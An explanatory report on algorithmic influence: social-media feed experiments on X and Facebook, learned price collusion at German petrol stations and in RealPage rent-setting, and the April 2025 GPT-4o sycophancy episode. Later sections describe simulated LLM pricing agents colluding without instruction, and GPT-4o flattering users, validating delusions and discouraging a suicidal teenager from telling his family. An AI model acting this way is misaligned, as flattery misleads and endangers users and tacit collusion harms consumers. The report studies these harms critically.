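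Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy posts was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 such posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes had removed 24 per cent of untrustworthy posts from the ranked feed throughout the experiment, the ordinary ranking would have shown about 78. By this rough calculation, the ordinary ranking would still have shown fewer untrustworthy posts than the chronological feed, but the gap would have been 22 per cent instead of 41.

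This correction is crude because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the emergency changes overlapped with only part of the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues add that a surge of election misinformation may have inflated their estimate.

Their criticism means that Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious ranking. It mainly concerns what people saw and does not show that the ordinary ranking would have changed anyone's opinions. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that the original team stood by its conclusions and stressed that they applied only to the ranking in use at the time. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said the researchers had not discussed the emergency changes widely, while Meta said it had been open about them. Meta returned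 to its earlier ranking in March 2021.

Another paper from the project, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), also found no effect on attitudes.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

In 2023 X let users choose between two feeds. "Following" showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. "For you" reordered these posts, hid some and added posts from accounts they didn't follow. Researchers could therefore run an experiment without X's cooperation by paying people to use one feed or the other. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with active American users recruited through the polling company YouGov.

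The researchers assigned each person to a feed at random. After an average of seven weeks, 4,965 people completed the final survey, and 85 per cent of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Before the experiment, 76 per cent had used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24 per cent the chronological one. Random assignment therefore produced four groups:

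| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Algorithm switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Republican policy priorities (average score, 0–100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Calls the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
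| Follows any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The first two columns show the effect of switching the algorithm on. Switching it on raised the priority people gave to issues Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points. It also made people more likely to reject the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and less likely to think well of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky. All the differences between these two columns are statistically significant.

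None of the differences between the last two columns is statistically significant. The group that started on the algorithmic feed was three times as large as the other, so a shortage of participants doesn't explain the lack of an effect.

Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, enough to move someone from the middle of the sample to about the 55th percentile. Switching the algorithm off moved the index 0.02 standard deviations in the same direction, and the published figures make a reversal of more than about 0.03 unlikely.

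Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that party loyalties may take longer to shift than opinions about current issues. However, other researchers have changed how hostile people feel towards the other party by re-ranking their feeds with a browser extension.

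Opinions seem to have shifted mainly among Republicans and independents. Democrats' views hardly moved, though the sample was too small for a reliable comparison.

### Accounts that people keep following

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. News organisations supplied 27 per cent of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11 per cent in the algorithmic one, while political activists supplied 22 and 27 per cent respectively. Conservative posts made up 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed and 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic one, and liberal posts made up 32 and 33 per cent. The algorithmic feed was therefore further to the right than the chronological one, but it still contained almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones.

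As a second-order consequence, people who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. The chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so posts from these activists would remain even if users turned off the ranking. After the experiment, posts from conservative accounts were 9 percentage points more common in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in those of people who had not. The researchers found no such gap before the experiment.

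A simple formula shows why a test that only switches the algorithm off can miss its influence. Suppose the algorithm affects opinions both through its current ranking and through the accounts it has led people to follow. Then:

effect of switching on = effect of current ranking + effect of newly followed accounts

effect of switching off = −(effect of current ranking)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ranking adds 0.02 standard deviations to conservative opinion and the newly followed accounts add 0.10. Switching the algorithm on would then raise conservative opinion by 0.12, but switching it off would lower it by only 0.02, which may be too small to detect. Researchers who tested only switching it off would conclude that the algorithm had almost no political influence.

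Guess and colleagues tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off. Their participants had been using ranked feeds, so Facebook's algorithm could have been influencing which pages they followed and which groups they joined for years. Gauthier and colleagues also point to a 2018 experiment in which people gave up Facebook altogether and became less polarised. Leaving Facebook removes posts from followed accounts as well as the ranking, so this result fits the explanation that the algorithm's effect persists through the accounts people follow. Testing that explanation directly would require an experiment that switches Facebook's algorithm on for people who have not been using it.

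The algorithm's lasting effect also matters for proposals to make chronological feeds the default. New users would start without its influence, but existing users would still follow the same accounts, including any they found through the algorithm.

Experiments on individuals can also miss collective effects because they don't switch everyone's feed at once. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) simulates what might happen if everyone did switch, using a model fitted to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. When every simulated user got a chronological feed, attention spread over more accounts and the audiences of different camps overlapped more. The model takes what politicians and outlets post as given and does not simulate opinions, so its results concern only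 the structure of the debate.

### How strong the evidence is

The main result comes from the 1,206 people who had started on the chronological feed, a sample small enough that the estimates are imprecise. The effect on policy priorities could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7 percentage points. The combined index is stronger evidence than any single question, because an effect that large would arise by chance only about four times in a thousand.

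These people had also actively chosen the chronological feed, and on average they were older, better educated and more likely to be white than people on the algorithmic feed. They used X more often, and more of them used it for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other in these respects and still found the asymmetry. They could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control, which might affect both the choice of feed and the reaction to a new one.

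The evidence that followed accounts explain the shift in opinions is weaker than the evidence for the shift itself. Only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed, and among them a difference of 3.7 percentage points is about ten people. Opinions on some questions shifted by more than that, so newly followed accounts would have had to be extraordinarily persuasive to explain the whole change. People who stayed on the algorithmic feed were also slightly less likely to follow a conservative account than people who had just switched to it, although they had presumably used it for longer. This comparison is weak evidence because the two groups differed from the start, but it does not support the explanation.

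Opinions may also persist by themselves. Someone who came to believe through their feed that the investigations into Trump are unjust will not necessarily change their mind when the feed changes. Such persistence would produce the same asymmetry even if nobody followed any new accounts.

The experiment did not switch the algorithm on and then off again for any participant. Gauthier and colleagues infer persistence from two separate groups, people who joined the algorithmic feed and people who left it. A direct test would move users of the chronological feed to the algorithmic one for seven weeks, return half of them to the chronological feed, and survey everyone again some months later. It would show whether the new opinions last and whether they last longer in people who keep following the new accounts.

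The experiment covered active users of one platform in one country during one summer, and X can change its algorithm at any time without telling researchers. The effects might still reach people who never open the app. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, points out that only about a fifth of American adults use X, but they include many journalists and politicians who carry its debates into other media. An effect on non-users would be a third-order consequence, which the experiment did not measure.

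### Whether X intended the shift

Elon Musk's political views and control of the algorithm may not fully explain why X's feed favours conservative content. He had owned the platform for more than six months when the experiment began, and publicly endorsed Trump about a year later. But Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that the feed Twitter introduced in 2016, long before Musk bought the company, already favoured right-wing content. Dolan (2026) reports in *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds* that researchers also found a tilt towards conservative and anti-Democratic content on TikTok, which had a different owner.

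Ranking by engagement could produce such a tilt without anyone intending it. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the algorithm promotes highly engaging political posts, which in this setting happened to be more conservative. In another country or year, the same kind of ranking might favour the left.

The earlier tilt does not rule out deliberate changes under Musk. A feed can lean right because of engagement and lean further because its owner wants it to. Distinguishing these causes would require X's internal records, or at least the ranking weights from before and after he took over. The experiment measured the algorithm's effect on people's opinions, not the company's reasons for building it that way.

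### Replies and users' own values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) offers one account of how engagement ranking on X can favour posts that users object to. The researchers recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, asked them about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and personal security, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. They then examined which posts from followed accounts the algorithm was more likely to put in the "For you" feed.

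For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between their ranking of the values and how strongly the algorithm favoured posts expressing them. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means they are opposite. Posts from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, the algorithm slightly favoured ones expressing values that people ranked lower, with an average correlation of −0.15.

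The table compares the algorithm's choices with people's own actions:

| Correlation with the user's values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm favoured | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly liked and reposted what they agreed with, but replied to a wider mix of posts. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats often reply to posts they object to. Because X has given predicted replies far more weight than predicted likes, the algorithm may show Democrats more such posts, which then attract more replies.

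This could help reconcile the study with the earlier experiment, in which Democrats' opinions hardly changed. Someone who argues with conservative posts sees more of them without being persuaded. But the two studies took place a year apart and measured different things, so the connection is speculative.

The evidence about replies is limited. The researchers analysed 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Only 6.8 per cent of engagement was replies, which would be about 65 if that share applies to these events. The study was also observational, and Epstein and colleagues call for an experiment to test whether replies cause the mismatch. The evidence for a difference between the parties is stronger, because the difference appeared again in a replication, where the algorithm's choices had a correlation of −0.20 with Democrats' values and 0.04 with Republicans'.

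An earlier audit of Twitter suggests that engagement is a poor proxy for what people want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that ranking by engagement left people dissatisfied with the political tweets it chose for them, which were often angrier and more hostile to the other side. But in Twitter's own A/B tests, the same algorithm made people spend more time on the platform.

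X has since acknowledged part of the problem. The day after Epstein and colleagues published their study, 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) included a reply from Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product. Bier wrote that the model predicting replies had been the largest source of "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger, and that the company was "aware that angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". In July 2026 X increased the weight of predicted replies fifteenfold for posts by friends, which Bier said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

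Bier gave no data for the improvement and did not say how long the company had known about the spread of ragebait. If it had known for years, it tolerated the problem, but it may still not have known that the algorithm was changing people's political opinions. Staff can see large numbers of angry replies in the data they already collect, but to detect a change in opinions they would have to survey users, including some who had not been using the algorithm.

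## Pricing software at German petrol stations

One company controls X's feed, but the owner of a petrol station controls only that station's prices. When competing stations both use pricing software, it can have an effect that neither owner could produce alone. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied Germany, where such software became widely available in 2017. In places with two or three stations, profit margins rose only if every station adopted it. The programs may have learned to stop undercutting each other, though the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that margins rose.

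### How a program learns not to undercut

Older pricing software follows rules that a person writes, such as "stay one cent below the station opposite", while newer software learns from results. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the German team, note in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that developers reveal little about their products. The developers' promotional material describes programs that take in competitors' prices, sales, costs and market conditions, set a price, and then adjust it according to what sells. The developers also say that most customers let the software run without human intervention.

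Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated sellers that use Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a value for every price it could charge in every situation. A situation is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the last period. The value estimates all future profit, with later profit counting for less. After each period the program updates the value of the price it has just charged:

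new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit now + δ × best value in the new situation)

The learning rate α determines how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ is the weight of the next period's profit relative to this period's. The program usually charges the price with the highest value, but sometimes tries a random price.

In this invented example, two stations each earn 10 a day at a high price, and the discount factor δ is 0.95. If one station undercuts the other, it earns 13 that day. The other station then cuts its price too, so the first earns 6 the next day and 8 the day after, before prices recover.

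| Day | Profit if the station keeps its price | Profit if it cuts once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 13 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Each later day | 10 | 10 |
| Total value on day 1 | 200 | 197.4 |

The price cut pays on the first day but loses money overall, which the program has to learn. If its table starts with a value of 205 for cutting and α is 0.15, the first cut lowers that value to 0.85 × 205 + 0.15 × 197.4, or about 203.9. After the seventh cut the value drops below 200, and the program keeps the high price except when it experiments. If the rival's program has learned the same thing, prices stay high. This can happen even if the owners have never spoken to each other and neither program was instructed to cooperate.

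### The simulated sellers

The example takes the rival's retaliation for granted. In the simulations, both programs started from scratch and had to learn to retaliate as well. They sold similar products that cost 1 to make and chose from 15 prices. Ordinary competition would have led to a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues measured where the programs ended up between these extremes:

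profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

With two sellers, the average gain was between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented. In the version the researchers examined most closely, the average gain was 85 per cent with two sellers, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

High prices could also mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program dropped its price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the cut. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods, and the cut cost the first program 3 to 4 per cent of its long-run profit. After a small cut, both programs went even lower in the next period, which looks more like punishment than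 a gradual return to the old price. When the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices, so that they could not retaliate, profits fell almost to the competitive level.

The main weakness of the simulations is that the programs learned slowly. With typical settings they needed about 850,000 periods to settle down, or eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. Profits started to rise much earlier, and a company could train its program in a simulator before using it. But what a program learns about one rival transfers poorly to another. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, though it recovered in less than a tenth of the original time. The competing programs were also of the same type, and different types might coordinate less easily.

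### Margins at the petrol stations

German petrol stations must disclose their prices, so a program can track every price change a rival makes. Researchers can use the same data to study the market, but the data do not identify which stations use pricing software. Harrington (2024) names one supplier, a2i Systems, whose product was widely adopted in Germany.

Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from changes in each station's behaviour. They used four markers: how many times a day the station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each marker, they found the week with the clearest break from the station's earlier pattern. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the breaks occurred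 in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were advertising the software.

Comparing stations that adopted pricing software with those that didn't could mislead, because a station may buy the software when its market is changing for other reasons. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand's headquarters may subsidise new technology at all its stations for reasons unrelated to local competition.

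By this method, Clark and Ershov report, adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent on average. The effect depended on local competition:

| Local market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| One station, no local rival | No increase |
| Two or three stations, only some adopt | No increase |
| Two or three stations, all adopt | Increase of almost 40% |

A margin is only the part of the price left after costs. If a station's margin is 8 cents a litre, a 40 per cent increase in it adds about 3 cents to the price.

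The estimates have changed over time. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in a working paper with the same title, put the increase at 9 per cent on average and 28 per cent in two-station markets where both stations adopted. A summary of Ershov's July 2024 talk (MSI, 2024) gives 30 per cent for markets where all stations adopted. The pattern is the same in every version, so we can be more confident in it than in any of the percentages.

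A chain that tried the software at one station, opposite a rival without it, would probably have seen no change in its margin. The margin changes only when the rival also has a program that adapts, which is a second-order consequence. As a third-order consequence, drivers pay more at both stations.

### Other explanations

Margins did not rise at stations without local rivals, which suggests that better pricing rules do not explain the rise at other stations. Harrington points out that petrol pricing is complex, so an outside developer may have a better rule than the one a station was using. A better rule might, for instance, charge more at times of day when drivers are in a hurry. This could raise margins without weakening competition, but it should also help stations without local rivals.

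The programs could also have raised prices by mistake. Calvano and colleagues mention earlier research on software that ignores competitors when it estimates demand. If two such programs happen to raise their prices together, each loses few customers and so underestimates how strongly customers respond to price. This, too, could happen only where rivals both use software, so it is consistent with the table.

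Stations' responses to each other fit retaliation better. Where all stations had adopted the software, they became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. Part of this finding may be circular, since a faster response to competitors was one of the signs used to identify adopters. The difference between cuts and increases is more informative, because a general gain in speed would have made stations quicker to match both.

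The study's weakest point is that it infers adoption from prices. A new manager or a change of strategy could alter two markers at once without any new software, and a station whose software changed its behaviour gradually could go unnoticed. Random errors like these would tend to hide an effect. A more serious error would arise if a brand changed its whole pricing policy in 2017, because the researchers would then have mistaken its stations for adopters. The brand-level prediction would not have corrected this, because it relies on the same inferred adoptions. An explanation based on such a change would still have to account for why margins rose only where every local rival also appeared to adopt.

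The researchers also could not see which product each station used. If competing stations bought different programs, the higher margins came from the interaction between separately controlled programs. If they bought the same one, its developer had influence over prices at both stations and might have passed information between them. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of the software stations use. They say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand.

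The public evidence does not show whether station owners expected the software to weaken competition. Developers promised higher profits, and legal scholars had been warning since 2015 that such programs might learn to collude. In most countries, a company that independently adopts pricing software breaks no competition law, even if prices rise as a result, because a violation requires communication or agreement between competitors.

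### Rent-setting software in the United States

American authorities alleged something closer to an agreement in the case of RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to the Justice Department, competing landlords gave RealPage confidential information about their rents and leases, which the software used to set prices for all of them. The department also alleged that the software limited price cuts and that RealPage held meetings where competitors exchanged sensitive information. By this account, RealPage could see what each landlord was doing, whereas the German stations needed only the prices their rivals posted on signs.

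Pricing software can also benefit tenants. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, cites evidence that the software makes rents respond faster to the market, which can lower rents in a downturn. In some theoretical models, better forecasts undermine cartels because each member can see when cheating would be most profitable.

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025. Under the settlement, RealPage would stop using competitors' confidential data to calculate rents, and any confidential data used to train its models would have to be at least 12 months old. It would also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts and accept a court-appointed monitor. It would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing, according to Newsday.

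A critic quoted by Common Dreams objected that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". The German study partly supports this objection, since margins rose in a market where prices were public. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, a large property manager, bans pooling different owners' confidential data but does not treat publicly advertised rents as confidential. If programs can learn from advertised rents not to undercut each other, these settlements will not prevent it.

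The federal case was still unfinished in 2026. In March, a judge approved a settlement with Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 rental units (Courthouse News). In May, the government defended its settlement with RealPage in court against criticism from a group that favours tougher enforcement (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). The Willow Bridge document suggests that the court had not yet entered the RealPage judgment in July. RealPage argued that the RealPage settlement left the states with nothing to sue over, but a group of states disputed this in September (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

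Tenants have done better in their own lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settling companies deny wrongdoing, and no court has decided whether they fixed rents. The settlements also limit what the authorities can recover. In July a judge ruled that the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia could seek fines and court orders but not compensation for residents (Law360, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). A judge has also cancelled the March 2027 date for the jury trial in the District's own case (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

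### Language models that set prices

The language model behind a chatbot can set prices from written instructions, without hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that earlier programs needed long training and that competitors might have been able to exploit them. Language models could remove both obstacles to coordination, which weakens the objection that it takes too long to matter in real markets.

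*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, updated August 2026) tested language models as competing sellers in simulated markets. The models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude. The researchers found that concern about starting a price war contributed to the high prices. The Q-learning programs discovered something similar by trial and error, but the language models did not need years of price wars to learn it.

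Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing a market between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models decided how much of several products to sell, and they split the products between themselves without being told to. Both experiments used simulated markets, so they do not show that language models have raised prices for real customers.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that courts could obtain a company's pricing program and test it in a simulated market, which they cannot do with a human manager. Such a test would be harder to interpret if the program used a language model. Fish and colleagues found that seemingly harmless changes to the wording of a model's instructions substantially affected how far prices rose. Investigators would need each seller's exact instructions as well as the model. A seller could also push up prices across a market by rewording a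 sentence that never mentions its competitors.

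## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The new version praised bad ideas, reinforced users' doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

The company had tried the update on real users, who liked it and came back more often. Some of its staff thought something was wrong, but managers launched the update anyway. The flattery was therefore, at least in part, a discounted effect. The mental health crises some users had that year are harder to classify and much harder to trace to the model.

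### How reward signals shape a chatbot

A language model learns to predict text from a huge amount of writing, and its developer then trains it to behave as an assistant. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's main account of the episode, describes this second stage. The model first learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes responses to a prompt, and OpenAI rates them and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

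The rating combines several reward signals. Each measures one quality of a response, such as whether it is correct, helpful or safe, or whether users like it. OpenAI has not disclosed how it combines them, but a simple version would have the same form as the ranking score of a feed:

reward = sum over all signals of (weight of the signal × score of the response on that signal)

A feed uses its score to choose among posts that other people wrote, whereas OpenAI uses the reward to change the model that writes the answers. A small shift in the weights can therefore affect the answers to every user, including answers on subjects nobody considered during training.

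The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's responses. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer an agreeable response to an accurate one. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

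An invented example shows how this can happen. Someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model writes a candid response and a flattering one. The primary signal scores the candid response 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. Engineers want to add two new signals, each of which scores the candid response 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9. Each new signal would take 30 per cent of the total weight from the primary signal.

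| Training recipe | Weight of primary signal | Candid response | Flattering response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| One new signal added | 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Both new signals added | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Training still favours the candid response when either new signal is added alone, but it starts to favour flattery when both are added. Engineers who test the changes one at a time will therefore miss the problem.

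OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) put more of the blame on one factor. It reported that the teams that examined the update concluded that training had given too much weight to the conversations users liked.

### The decision to launch

The update went through OpenAI's usual checks, and most of the results were good.

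| Check before launch | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, also answers about suicide and health | Among the best of the versions considered |
| A/B test | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users liked it |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Whether the model's behaviour felt right | Slightly "off", according to some testers |

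None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. Engineers had made many versions of the update and tested the best few on users. Staff called the winning version HH. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. In early 2023, OpenAI had begun tracking how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, remembers that this was controversial among researchers. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned had become an important measure of success.

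HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what the company calls a "vibe check". A member of the team said HH felt off. It was too eager to prolong the conversation and validated users in over-the-top language.

The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a channel on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. The employees were also speaking months later, knowing how the launch had turned out. The difference affects how harshly to judge the decision, because overruling specialists who have identified a fault is worse than overlooking vague unease.

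OpenAI does not dispute that it had to choose between positive signals from users and its testers' views. It launched the update because of the user signals, and a week later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test seems to have measured users' preferences correctly. But people tend to enjoy flattery, so a test of what they enjoy will record this fault as an improvement. OpenAI admitted in its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is still a proxy, although probably a better one. YouTube made a similar change when it supplemented watch time with viewer surveys.

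### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April, and it reached all users the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

Users soon began posting examples of the chatbot's flattery. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it answered that the idea had potential. Fortune reported that when another user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the chatbot replied, "That's incredibly powerful."

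By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

Users in the A/B test liked a model that the public mocked. The people who complained were OpenAI's most vocal users and may not have been typical. Publicity probably also changed how people read the praise. Someone told that their plan is brilliant may take this as a considered judgement until they see screenshots of the chatbot praising everyone's plans. Participants in a small private test have no such screenshots, so the test could not have captured this reaction.

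The rollback did not end the flattery. It restored a version from late March, which staff called GG. OpenAI described the restored model as more balanced, but Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI tolerated GG's flattery rather than go back further because, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions.

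### Crises among users

In March 2025, before the HH update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders began receiving strange emails about conversations with ChatGPT. The writers believed it understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to investigate.

Over the following months some users lost touch with reality. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an accountant in New York whom ChatGPT encouraged to believe he was living in a computer simulation. A recruiter in Toronto became convinced he had discovered a formula that would break the internet. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine went to hospital and three died, including Adam Raine, a California teenager who had started talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and took his own life in April. The chatbot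 sometimes suggested he call a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family.

HH was available for only about four days, so it cannot explain most of these cases. GG and earlier versions are more plausible contributors. Faults other than flattery may also have played a part. After Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, which is a different fault from excessive agreement.

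The Times looked for people who had suffered crises, so its cases can't show how common such crises are. OpenAI later estimated the scale of the problem from a sample of conversations. It found that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users, this comes to

800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people

A further 0.15 per cent, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

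These figures don't show that the chatbot caused anyone's illness. A service with 800 million users will have many who already suffer from psychosis or mania. The analysts looked for possible signs of these conditions in conversations and did not diagnose anyone. They also did not compare users with similar people who did not use ChatGPT. They made the estimate after OpenAI introduced a less flattering model in August 2025, so it does not measure the effect of HH or GG.

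The figures show how a launch test could miss a serious harm. If OpenAI ran an A/B test with 100,000 people in each group, about 70 in each would show these signs anyway. If the new version raised that number by a tenth, the test group would contain about 77. A difference of seven could easily be chance, so the test would probably miss it. Across all 800 million users, the same increase would affect 56,000 people.

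Altman described a risk of serious problems for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told the Times that this may understate the risk, because some studies suggest that 5 to 15 per cent of people are prone to delusional thinking. Those percentages estimate how many people might be vulnerable, not how many a chatbot has harmed.

### Earlier warnings

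OpenAI's staff had discussed emotional dependence on chatbots in 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release. At the time, an app called Replika was using OpenAI's technology to offer artificial companions, and many users fell in love with them. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing guidance. Some colleagues shared her concern, while others argued that adults should be free to choose such companions. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together.

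Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky. She said some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

Her statement is good evidence that people inside OpenAI understood the general danger, but it does not show that anyone in April 2025 predicted what HH or GG would do to particular users. OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. The company had been warned about this type of harm but had not set up a way to measure how common it was.

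Another warning came from research that OpenAI began with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the autumn of 2024. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Its humanlike voice mode made no difference to these outcomes, though the researchers had expected it to. Lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more, so the research does not establish that heavy use harmed them. But it should have made OpenAI wary of treating more frequent use as a sign that a new version was better for its users.

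### What flattery does to ordinary users

The strongest causal evidence concerns a milder harm than psychosis. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and several with freely available weights.

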